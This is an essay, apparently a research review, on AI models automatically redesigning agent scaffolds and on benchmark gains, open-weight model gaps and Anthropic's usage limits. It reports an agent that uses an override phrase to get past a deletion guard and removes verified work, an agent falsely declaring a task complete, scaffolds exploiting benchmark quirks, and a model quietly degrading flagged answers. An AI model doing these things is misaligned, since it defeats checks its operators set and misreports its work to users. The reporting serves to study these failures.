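The addition is about 80 lines long and saves the two to four turns that an agent usually spends finding out what is on the machine. The final scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, most of which need specialised software, such as chess engines or biology tools.

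In the tenth round, the designer used a lesson from an earlier search, where telling agents not to clean up had apparently added 18 points. Saved experience can therefore carry over from one search to the next, but the designer was still the same model in the same scaffold, with more notes to read.

### A prediction for every edit

A month after Meta-Harness, *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a loop that records the reason for each edit to the scaffold and later checks whether the edit worked. GPT-5.4 both designed the scaffold and used it to do the tasks. The starting scaffold gave it little more than a command line. Over ten rounds (about 32 hours), the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. Codex, a scaffold designed by engineers, scored 71.9 per cent.

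Each round ran every task twice, so the improvement is 13 more successes in 178 attempts. As with Meta-Harness, the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks, and the result is the best of the ten rounds, so it probably overstates the improvement a little.

The loop treats traces very differently from how Meta-Harness does. In a blog post also titled *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Liu puts the traces from one round at roughly 10 million tokens. A separate agent reads them and writes a report on each task. When one attempt at a task succeeded and the other failed, the designer can look for the point where they diverged. The designer first reads an overview of about 10,000 tokens that combines the reports. It can also open the raw traces, but for about 56 per cent of the failed tasks it made its edits after reading only that task's report.

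This seems to conflict with the ablation by Lee and colleagues, in which summaries were no substitute for traces. The two results may be compatible, because an agent's report on a failure it has investigated can contain much more than a short summary, and the designer could go back to the original traces when needed. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same tasks with the same designer, so it is unclear how much of the raw traces a designer needs.

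For every edit, the designer has to record which tasks failed, why, and what it changed in response. It also has to predict which tasks the edit will fix and which it might break. After the next round of tests, the loop compares these predictions with the results and reverses edits that didn't work. Each edit is saved separately in version control, so the loop can undo one without losing the others. The designer can't change the tests, the model's settings or the original instructions.

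In one task, the agent must write a program that renders an image. In both attempts in the fourth round, the agent produced a correct image, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. In response, the designer changed the command-line tool. Once a final check succeeds, the tool records which files the check covered and blocks any command that would delete them, unless the agent adds a special override phrase. Both attempts passed in the next round.

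By the seventh round, however, the working model had begun to use the override. On another task it set up a web page, confirmed that the page worked, and then deleted it with the override phrase attached, to leave things clean for grading. The designer removed the override for finished work like this. That edit and a second one, which made warnings harder to overlook, preceded the largest jump of the run, from 73.0 to 77.0 per cent.

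Meta-Harness had found the same weakness when its clean-up instruction made agents delete things they needed. Two separate searches found it, which suggests the fault is real, but both used the same benchmark, so it might matter less in other work.

The records also show that the designer was much better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. On average, about a third of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed, compared with 6.5 per cent for random guesses, and its lists included half of all the fixes that occurred. Over nine rounds, it listed 43 tasks as at risk, but only 5 of them broke, along with 40 it hadn't listed. A designer like this can't skip the tests, because even an edit made for good reasons can break tasks it didn't expect to affect.

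Two earlier versions of the loop had done worse. To save time, the team first used only the 30 hardest tasks. The number solved fluctuated between 16 and 20 for ten rounds, and the scaffold filled with tricks for individual tasks, including a fast method for computing Fibonacci numbers. The team then switched to all 89 tasks and told the designer which kinds of edit to prefer. The tricks disappeared, but the score stalled at 75.3 per cent. It reached 77.0 per cent after the team deleted most of this advice and began running each task twice.

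Liu concludes that people should supply good feedback and leave the method to the designer. Lee and colleagues likewise advise against prescribing how the designer should diagnose failures. But the difference between 75.3 and 77.0 is about three attempts out of 178, and the team changed two things at once, so this run only weakly supports the conclusion.

Lin and colleagues also tested parts of the final scaffold by adding each one separately to the original. A memory file with twelve lessons raised the score to 75.3 per cent, the new tools raised it to 73.0, and the code that monitors the agent between steps raised it to 71.9. The new system prompt lowered it to 67.4. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the complete scaffold gained only 7.3. Several parts make the agent check its work before finishing, and using all of them wastes turns on repeated checks. If this is typical, a loop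 that keeps adding good edits will gain less than the sum of their separate gains, unless the designer also learns to remove parts that have become redundant.

The finished scaffold raised the scores of models from three other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points on the same benchmark. It made almost no difference to success on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.4 solved only two more of the 500 problems with it than with the starting scaffold (75.6 per cent against 75.2 per cent), but it used 12 per cent fewer tokens. This matches the comparisons of hand-built scaffolds, which also differed more in cost than in the number of ordinary bugs they fixed.

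## Whether stronger models design better scaffolds

The third premise is that better models make bigger improvements to scaffolds. If they do, a better agent or a newly released model makes the next round more productive. Otherwise, the loop has no feedback, and the score rises at the same rate however good the designer becomes.

Swapping the designer model is a test that favors this premise, because a frontier model and a small one usually differ far more than the same model does in two different scaffolds. If that swap hardly changes the quality of the designs, giving the designer a better scaffold probably won't improve them much either. Two studies from 2026 tried the swap and reached nearly opposite results.

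### Seven designers with similar results

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, compared seven models as scaffold designers, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. (A different team wrote *Agentic Harness Engineering*.) The comparison used three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; MCP-Atlas, where each of 500 tasks takes a few calls to outside software services; and SkillsBench, which has 86 tasks in fields such as data analysis and audio production.

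The working model attempts the tasks in batches. After each batch, the designer reads the traces and the grader's feedback and edits the scaffold, which the working model then uses for the next batch. The designers mostly edited skills, which are written procedures that the working model can load when needed. On MCP-Atlas they could also change the prompt and add to a memory file. They could not edit the tools. The table shows each designer's average gain, in percentage points, across three working models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B), next to the designer's own success rate on SWE-bench.

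| Designer | Own SWE-bench score (%) | SWE-bench gain | MCP-Atlas gain | SkillsBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

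The best and worst designers are never more than 3.1 points apart, and a different model comes first on each benchmark. Qwen3-32B could fix hardly any SWE-bench bugs itself, yet its instructions helped other models about as much as those from Opus 4.6.

In one SkillsBench task, the agent has to count events in a stream of job records. Opus 4.6 left out a filter for finished jobs and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by Qwen3.5-9B and also with one written by Opus 4.6. The two skills listed the same five steps and differed only in wording and programming details. This is only one example, but it suggests why the designers performed alike. Both had seen the traces and the grader's feedback, and writing a useful skill from them may not take a very strong model.

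Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend their money on the model that does the task. Opus 4.6 with its least helpful designer beat Qwen3-235B with its most helpful one by 18.6 to 35.2 points.

The 3.1 points understate how much the designers differed, because the gains were small. On MCP-Atlas, the best designer's gain was six times the worst one's, and the two strongest models came first and second. The scoring also narrows the gaps. The working model attempts each task with the scaffold as it stood before the designer saw that task. This keeps answers from leaking into the score, but the average then includes early tasks, attempted before the designer had changed much. Unlike those in Meta-Harness, the designers also could not test several versions on the same tasks and keep the best.

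### Which working models benefit

Lin and colleagues then compared how much different working models gained, taking the best result from three designers for each. On SWE-bench, the mid-strength models gained most, with Qwen3-235B up 19.3 points and GPT-OSS-120B up 15.8. Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 points, and the other two Claude models about the same. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained 4.4. MCP-Atlas showed a similar but milder pattern, with a peak of 7.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B. Results on SkillsBench were more erratic, with Haiku 4.5 gaining 15.1 points and Qwen3-235B only 1.1.

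The strong models already solved most of the SWE-bench tasks, so they had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had the most room but often failed to use what the designer gave it. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in only 25 per cent of its attempts, compared with 96 per cent for Opus 4.6. In one attempt it picked the right skill but put the loading request in a message that also contained its plan. The environment accepted loading requests only when they were sent alone, so the skill never loaded.

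Even when Qwen3-32B did load a skill, it followed the instructions 14 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 judged this with the models' names hidden. One skill for making an audiobook listed several text-to-speech methods to try in turn. The first failed because of a missing file, and Qwen3-32B never tried the others. By the tenth turn it had declared the task complete without producing a valid recording. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence to the instructions fell from 0.52 just after loading a skill to 0.13 at the end of the task, while Opus 4.6's fell from 0.89 to 0.80.

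A designer with access to the agent's code might have fixed the loading problem by making the agent accept longer messages. How much a weak working model gains therefore depends partly on what the designer can edit. *HarnessX* (2026), which evolves other parts of the scaffold as well as the written instructions, reports its largest gains for the weaker working models.

Results for strong models agree better. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a ten-round search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model already solved 70.8 per cent of the tasks with the Terminus 2 scaffold, and none of the ten new scaffolds did better. The paper attributes this to a lack of room for improvement, though 26 of the 89 tasks were still unsolved. Either those tasks need abilities that no scaffold can supply, or ten attempts were too few to find the right change. If they do need such abilities, a new model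 that both designs the scaffold and works in it could be a better designer and still produce smaller gains, because it needs less help from the scaffold.

### Nine designers with different results

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between designers. Every scaffold used the same working model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all nine designers had the same tools and instructions. They started with a scaffold that contained only a command line and a way to submit an answer, and they could rewrite all of it. Each designer had up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours to improve the scaffold on 160 search tasks. The researchers then tested each submitted scaffold on 448 held-out tasks.

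The three kinds of task are web research questions, office work such as preparing documents and spreadsheets, and general work for a digital assistant. For comparison, Huang and colleagues tested a different human-built scaffold on each kind of task. The table gives the gains over the starting scaffold in percentage points.

| Designer | Web research | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
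| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.8 | 3.2 | 11.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 24.6 | −0.6 | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 22.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Human engineers | 35.0 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 17.8 |

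The human-built scaffolds still scored slightly higher overall, at 47.5 against 46.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold. The model designers had the harder job, since each had to write one scaffold for all the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold sorted incoming tasks by type and gave each type its own prompts and tools.

On the general tasks, two designers beat the human engineers, but only by 38 tasks out of 64 to 36. GPT-5.6 Sol, the designer with the top result, used more than $500 of computing, compared with less than $40 for GLM-5.2 and less than $1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

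Most of the gain came from web research. The overall score gives web research and office work a weight of 0.4 each and general tasks 0.2, so for GPT-5.6 Sol

$$0.4 \times 32.8 + 0.4 \times 3.2 + 0.2 \times 11.0 \approx 13.1 + 1.3 + 2.2 = 16.6$$

Web research accounted for 79 per cent of its gain and office work for 8 per cent. For GLM-5.2, nearly all of the gain came from web research, which also explains about 8 points of the 10.4-point gap between the best and worst designers.

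The starting scaffold had no web search tool, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 11.7 per cent of the research questions with it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote tools to search the web and fetch pages, and a filter that removes a page's scripts and styling but keeps its links. Any competent engineer would start with tools like these, but the gains still varied by designer. Gemma-4-31B's scaffold raised the score by about 12 points, five others raised it by 22 to 25, and the top three raised it by 33 to 35.

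On office work, all nine designers scored within 3.9 points of one another, and Gemma-4-31B did better than Claude Opus 4.8. The office tasks alone would have led to the same conclusion that Lin and colleagues reached. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already did fairly well on these tasks with the bare scaffold, and even the human engineers added only 5.5 points.

A weaker working model had more room to improve. When Huang and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its office score rose from 14.2 to 33.0 with Qwen3.7-Max as the designer and to 34.0 with GLM-5.2. Large gains are therefore possible on office tasks, but the two designers' results were again close.

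### Rounds that undid earlier progress

To test whether the designers' success depended on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Huang and colleagues tried two other working models, each with two designers. The overall score rose in all four cases, by 4.7 to 15.3 points. They call the scaffolds transferable, but they appear to have run a new search for each working model. If so, the test shows that the designers can help different models, but not that a finished scaffold carries over from one model to another. When Qwen3.7-Max designed a scaffold for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

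Several designers found their best scaffold early and then made it worse. Qwen3.6-27B raised its score on the search tasks from 33.0 to 49.7 in ten rounds. In round fifteen, it added a faulty checking step that crashed 159 of the 160 tasks. After repairs, the scaffold scored 45.4. Qwen3.6-27B attributed the difference to noise and submitted this scaffold instead of the earlier version. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached its peak of 46.5 in round three but submitted a scaffold that scored 42.6. It opened the raw traces only four times and ran its last two tests on unchanged code.

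Kimi K2.7 Code was more careful. It reached 45.9 in round thirteen, failed seven times to improve on that score, and restored the round-thirteen version. Yet it finished slightly below the other two on the held-out tasks, so a difference of a few points on the search tasks did not reliably predict the final result. Still, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 both did better with 20 rounds than with 10.

### Explaining the disagreement

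Lin and colleagues let designers change little except written instructions, while Huang and colleagues let them change all the code. But designers can perform alike even when they have access to the code. In *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five designers rewrite a scaffold for Qwen3.5-Plus and test eight versions each on SWE-bench tasks. When the designers worked from the full history of earlier attempts, as in Meta-Harness, the final scaffolds scored between 56.6 and 59.0 per cent on held-out tasks. When the system organised that history into linked hypotheses and results, the scaffolds scored between 61.0 and 65.6 per cent.

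GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro were tested in both this experiment and Evo-Bench. They finished 7.2 points apart in Evo-Bench, but here they tied at 59.0 with the first method and were one point apart with the second. Zhang and colleagues did not test small designers, which might have done worse with the same freedom. Still, access to the code cannot be the whole explanation.

Evo-Bench's starting point and choice of tasks probably explain more. Its initial scaffold has no web tools, so a good designer has something large to add, whereas the agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment already had the tools they needed. Huang and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks on which better scaffolds improve results. They had four models design scaffolds for a separate set of tasks, kept twelve of the scaffolds, and ran 2,329 candidate tasks in each. They then removed nearly all the tasks on which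 the better scaffolds had no advantage, and favoured those on which the advantage was most consistent.

Selecting tasks this way makes the benchmark sensitive, just as an exam works better without questions that good and poor students answer equally well. But it also makes the differences between designers look larger than they would on ordinary tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which took the top three places, were also three of the four models that designed the twelve scaffolds, so the selected tasks may favour the kind of scaffold they write.

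How much a stronger designer helps can also depend on how much it has to decide for itself. Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this with designers that could edit only a written skill for the small model Qwen3.5-4B. In one condition, a fixed procedure determined which traces the designer read, how large its edits could be and which edits to keep. Replacing a medium-sized designer, Qwen3.5-27B, with GPT-5.5 then added only 2.4 points on mathematics questions and 0.6 on SearchQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When the designer instead chose what to examine, what to try and when to stop, the same replacement added 16.1 points on mathematics and 7.1 on SearchQA.

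Qwen3.5-4B, the weakest designer, could not issue any valid commands when it had to run the process itself. With the fixed procedure, it raised the mathematics score from 30.7 to 55.7 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, but slightly lowered the SearchQA score.

These are single runs, and the mathematics gains may partly reflect the grading. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) audited twelve benchmarks and traced most gains of this size to quirks such as a grader that accepts only one answer format. This objection applies less to SearchQA, because the gains there were modest, and the same pattern appears on its 1,400 questions.

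Other results fit the same explanation. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) kept the procedure fixed and replaced the entire designer agent, built on Claude Code, with one built on DeepSeek Harness. The original produced a gain of 11.9 points, and two runs of the replacement produced gains of 10.5 and 9.3. These differences are smaller than the noise, and both agents made much the same repairs. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), by contrast, models had to develop agents largely on their own. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and scaffold beat the human-built agents, and four of those five used proprietary frontier models.

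A designer's strength therefore seems to matter most when the designer has to organise the work. If so, Liu's advice to leave the method to the designer would suit a frontier model but not a small one. Engineers could also use a good procedure to make up for some of a designer's weakness, and specialised training may do the same. *Evo²* (2026) updates the designer's weights by training it on the results of its scaffold edits.

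Noise makes all these comparisons harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues repeated seven scaffold-improvement methods across 1,030 runs. They estimated that detecting a true 3.4-point difference between two methods would take about 5 runs of each on the least noisy of four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Huang and colleagues ran each designer only once, so the half-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 is not evidence that either designs better scaffolds, though the 10-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma-4-31B is less likely to be noise.

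Noise can also hide a real advantage inside the loop. Zeng and colleagues tested common methods for choosing between two candidate skills for Terminal-Bench tasks and found that they picked the better one no more often than chance. A stronger designer may have better ideas, but the agent improves no faster if the loop keeps the wrong ones. This could make designers look equal on bug fixes, where each change adds little, and unequal on web research, where a good search tool adds 20 points or more. A compounding loop would spend most of its rounds on small changes, after the missing tools are in place, and the evidence that stronger designers do better is weakest for those changes.

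## Scaffolds designed by proprietary models for open-weight models

The two strongest designers in Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, are proprietary, so people can use them only on their developers' terms. But the scaffolds they write are ordinary code, and anyone who has the files can run a different model in them. A proprietary model can therefore improve agents built on open-weight models, and the improvement remains after the designer has finished.

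Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, tested this with a system called Life-Harness, first released in May 2026. GPT-5.5 designed the scaffold, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters, did the tasks.

### How Life-Harness works

Xu and colleagues chose eight environments with fixed rules. In three, the agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company respectively. The others are ALFWorld (a text game about household chores), WebShop (buying products online), DBBench (database queries), OS (command-line tasks) and AppWorld (operating several apps through their APIs).

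The system's design followed a review of Qwen3-4B's failures on training tasks. In some, the model chose a reasonable action but wrote it as ordinary text instead of a tool request, so nothing happened. In others, it made a correctly formatted request that broke the environment's rules, such as finishing a task with the wrong tool. Sometimes every step was valid, but the model repeated itself until it ran out of turns. The remaining failures were reasoning errors.

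A Life-Harness scaffold can intervene at four points. Before a task begins, it adds rules and known pitfalls to the tool descriptions. It then looks up the most relevant written procedure and puts it in the prompt. Before each action reaches the environment, the scaffold corrects obvious formatting errors and blocks actions that are certain to fail. After each action, it checks whether the agent is stuck and, if so, suggests how to proceed. In the airline environment, for example, it rejects bookings for more than five passengers, and after a cancellation it adds the exact refund amount to the result the model sees.

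In each round, Qwen3-4B attempts up to 50 training tasks. GPT-5.5 reads the traces and edits the scaffold at one or more of the four points. If the new code fails a basic check, GPT-5.5 can try to repair it up to three times. The new scaffold replaces the old one only if Qwen3-4B solves more of the same tasks with it. After six rounds, Xu and colleagues freeze the scaffold for each environment and test it on tasks the search did not use.

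### Gains and cost

For comparison, they ran Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering with the same two models, the same training tasks and the same number of rounds. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks in seven of the environments that Qwen3-4B solved in a single attempt.

| Environment | Original scaffold | Meta-Harness | Agentic Harness Engineering | Life-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
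| ALFWorld | 16.5 | 35.8 | 89.0 | 88.1 |
| WebShop | 29.5 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| OS | 21.5 | 25.7 | 37.5 | 39.6 |
| DBBench | 44.0 | 50.3 | 57.3 | 65.0 |
| Airline | 35.0 | 11.7 | 35.0 | 60.0 |
| Shop | 48.0 | 33.3 | 45.8 | 63.0 |
| Phone company | 25.8 | 50.8 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| Average | 31.5 | 35.7 | 56.9 | 64.5 |
| Tokens for all seven searches (millions) | – | 222 | 644 | 204 |

Life-Harness doubled the average score. It used about 8 per cent fewer tokens than Meta-Harness and about 68 per cent fewer than Agentic Harness Engineering. It also made the agent more reliable, raising the share of airline tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in all three attempts from 5 to 50 per cent.

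Meta-Harness did badly here, and in two environments its scaffolds were worse than the original. The comparison probably understates what Meta-Harness can do, because it ran for six rounds instead of the typical 20. Its designer also has to work out where to intervene, whereas people had already studied this model's failures and built Life-Harness's four intervention points around them. The airline test has only 20 tasks, so the airline figure is imprecise for every method.

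In some environments, the scaffold performs much of the task itself. The ALFWorld scaffold tracks which places the agent has visited and what it saw there, determines the next step, and proposes a specific action. If turns are running out and the agent is holding the right object in the right place, the scaffold can put the object down without waiting for the model. When Xu and colleagues removed the progress monitor, accuracy fell to about 12 per cent, below the score with the original scaffold. Much of the gain on ALFWorld therefore comes from a program that encodes how the game works. That program is adequate for someone who only needs these household tasks done, but it is useless for anything else, and GPT-5.5 had to produce a separate scaffold for each environment.

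### The same scaffolds with other models

Xu and colleagues then ran 17 other open-weight models in the scaffolds that GPT-5.5 had designed for Qwen3-4B, without changing anything. Counting Qwen3-4B, scores rose in 132 of the 144 combinations of model and environment. The effect was smaller on AppWorld, where the average over all 18 models rose from 25.5 to 30.8 per cent.

One of the 17 models, xLAM-2-32B, is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that its developers trained further on tasks similar to the airline and shop tasks. Qwen2.5-32B without this further training scored 7.5 points higher on the airline and shop tasks in the new scaffolds than xLAM-2-32B did in the original scaffolds. xLAM-2-32B also improved in the new scaffolds, so they still helped a model that had been trained on similar tasks.

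Even frontier models gained a little, with average scores over the seven environments in the table rising by 2.8 points for GPT-5.5, 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. The largest gains were in the shop environment, where Gemini went from 68.3 to 80.8 per cent and Opus from 72.5 to 84.2, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 72.5. A scaffold that repairs a small model's mistakes can evidently also catch some of a large model's, at least where the rules are strict and a program can check them.

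### Open-weight models that improve their own scaffolds

Xu and colleagues used only GPT-5.5 as the designer, so their results don't show that the designer has to be proprietary. A month later, *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three open-weight models, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5, redesign their own scaffolds without help from a stronger model. Each model started with a short prompt and basic tools for files and commands.

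A round of Self-Harness has three stages:

1. **Mining failures.** The model attempts a set of search tasks. The system labels each failed run with what the grader rejected, what the agent had done to cause it, and the general habit behind it. Failures with identical labels form a group, and large groups that a scaffold change could plausibly fix come first.
2. **Proposing small edits.** The same model, running in its current scaffold, reads a summary of these groups, along with behaviour worth preserving and edits that it has already tried. It proposes several different edits. Each has to address one kind of failure and leave the rest of the scaffold alone.
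3. **Regression tests.** The system tests each edit on the search tasks and on a second set whose traces the model never sees. It keeps an edit only if the score rises on at least one set and falls on neither. If several edits pass, it merges them.

In one command-line task, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. One of the scaffold edits it later proposed adds a message after a tool error, telling the model to create any missing file immediately. With the edited scaffold, it rewrote the script, tested the output and left the file in place. MiniMax M2.5 instead tended to explore for too long. Its scaffold edits add instructions to produce a first version of the output early and to change course after 50 tool calls.

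The newest version of the paper covers three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on the second set of tasks, before and after.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

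Zhang and colleagues call these tasks held-out, but their method uses the scores on them to choose which edits to keep, so it is unsurprising that none of the nine results fell. Some of the gains are tiny. GLM-5 had one more success in 66 attempts on SWE-bench Verified. On AppWorld, however, it went from 74 to 140 successes in 180 attempts, a gain far too large to attribute to lucky selection.

AppWorld is the only benchmark that both papers used, and the gains in Self-Harness are larger than the average of 5.3 points in Life-Harness. This may be because each model was fixing its own mistakes instead of using fixes made for another model. But the models and starting scaffolds also differ, so we can't tell from these papers how much a proprietary designer adds. Evo-Bench is better evidence because it gave every designer the same task. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came within three points of GPT-5.6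 Sol on it.

Very small models, like the Qwen3.5-4B in Xue and Yang's experiment, probably do need outside help, but a larger open-weight model could provide it.

### The gap between open and closed models

Most estimates of the gap are in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and looks up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights appeared in early November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

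How far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones depends on the benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private data and four to six months on public ones. Public benchmarks may therefore make open-weight models look better than they are.

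Raschka doesn't mention scaffolds, and neither do Epoch AI's summaries of its estimates, so these figures may mix differences between models with differences between scaffolds. Scaffolds don't explain the whole gap, though, because open-weight models also trailed in comparisons that used the same scaffold for every model. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* described one such comparison, a Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard on which GLM-5.2 scored about four points below Claude Opus 4.8 at less than a fifth of the cost. The security company Hacktron ran eight models in its own scaffold to look for known flaws in a web application. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Hacktron's founders Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, reports that the open-weight models trailed narrowly, though this was a small test on one application.

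Testing models in the same scaffold isolates the model's contribution, but users care about the best agent they can put together. They can already combine open-weight models with proprietary companies' scaffolds. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach did this by changing only the model behind Anthropic's product.

The Life-Harness results give a rough idea of how much a better scaffold could narrow the gap between open-weight and frontier models. With the original scaffolds, Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, averaged 31.5 per cent over the seven environments and GPT-5.5 averaged 76.0, a gap of 44.5 points. When both used the new scaffolds, they averaged 64.5 and 78.8, which cut the gap by about two-thirds, to 14.3 points.

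Better scaffolds won't do much to narrow the gap that Raschka measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the frontier, so it would probably gain about as much as the frontier models did. Scaffolds matter more for models that people can run on their own hardware. In a Mozilla chart cited by Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the leading model. For a narrow job with clear rules, a scaffold written by a designer model could make up much of that difference.

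### Limits on using models to build AI

Anthropic restricts some of this use, though its rules are mainly about building models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the document describing the model's abilities and safeguards), released with the model on 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced limits on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models. The original text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, covered requests about pretraining, large training clusters and chip design, which Fable 5 would answer less effectively without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026).

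Within two days, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to the older Opus 4.8, and users can see when this happens. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision. The restriction still applies to both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's help page, which gives as examples training infrastructure, chip design and the development of kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

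These examples do not include designing scaffolds. If the safeguard flagged a request to improve a scaffold, the request would go to Opus 4.8, which is also a strong scaffold designer, so the user would lose little.

The terms of service are broader but harder to apply. The original system card stated that using Claude to develop competing models already violates them. mkotlikov writes in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the consumer terms also forbid using Claude to build competing products. A scaffold does not change an open-weight model's weights, so the result is hard to call a competing model. But a company that sells an agent running in that scaffold might still be selling a competing product.

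Anthropic's main argument for enforcing its terms through the model is that otherwise the developers most willing to break them would benefit most. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues for keeping a large lead, because democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, helping Chinese open-weight models catch up reduces the time available for caution. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument and disputes it, reporting that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. One way to widen the lead is to push ahead with recursive self-improvement, which would speed up the development that Amodei wants to slow.

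Critics also objected to the effect on outside researchers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported worries that the limits would hinder academic work. The Next Web (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently. It also reported that experts expected the restriction to work against Chinese developers. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the move to visible refusals but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

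One critic, quoted by Fortune (2026), proposed the reverse policy. To keep the frontier from advancing, the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Competitors could then catch up, but the frontier would advance again as soon as one of them used the model to overtake the leader.

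## What the measured gains consist of

The fourth premise is that the gains are general. Nearly every gain reported so far is a difference between two benchmark scores, and a score can rise even if the design is no better. The new scaffold may exploit a quirk of the benchmark, in which case the gain won't carry over to other tasks. Or it may let the model work longer on each task, which does help elsewhere, but developers could have given the old scaffold the same extra compute without searching for a new design.

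### Splitting a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) measured how much each of these contributes. Let *S*(*H*) be the average score of scaffold *H* on the search tasks, where *H*₀ is the original scaffold and *Ĥ* is the new one. An analysis agent builds two more scaffolds for comparison, and a person checks both.

One of them, *H*₀ˢᶜᵃˡᵉ, is the original scaffold with as much test-time compute as the new one uses. If the new scaffold calls the model ten times as often, the original gets ten attempts at each task, and the score counts the majority answer or the best attempt, depending on the benchmark. The other, *Ĥ*ⁿᵉᵘᵗʳᵃˡ, is the new scaffold with its shortcuts switched off and everything else left alone. Then

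$$O = S(\hat H) - S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})$$

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

$$G = S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

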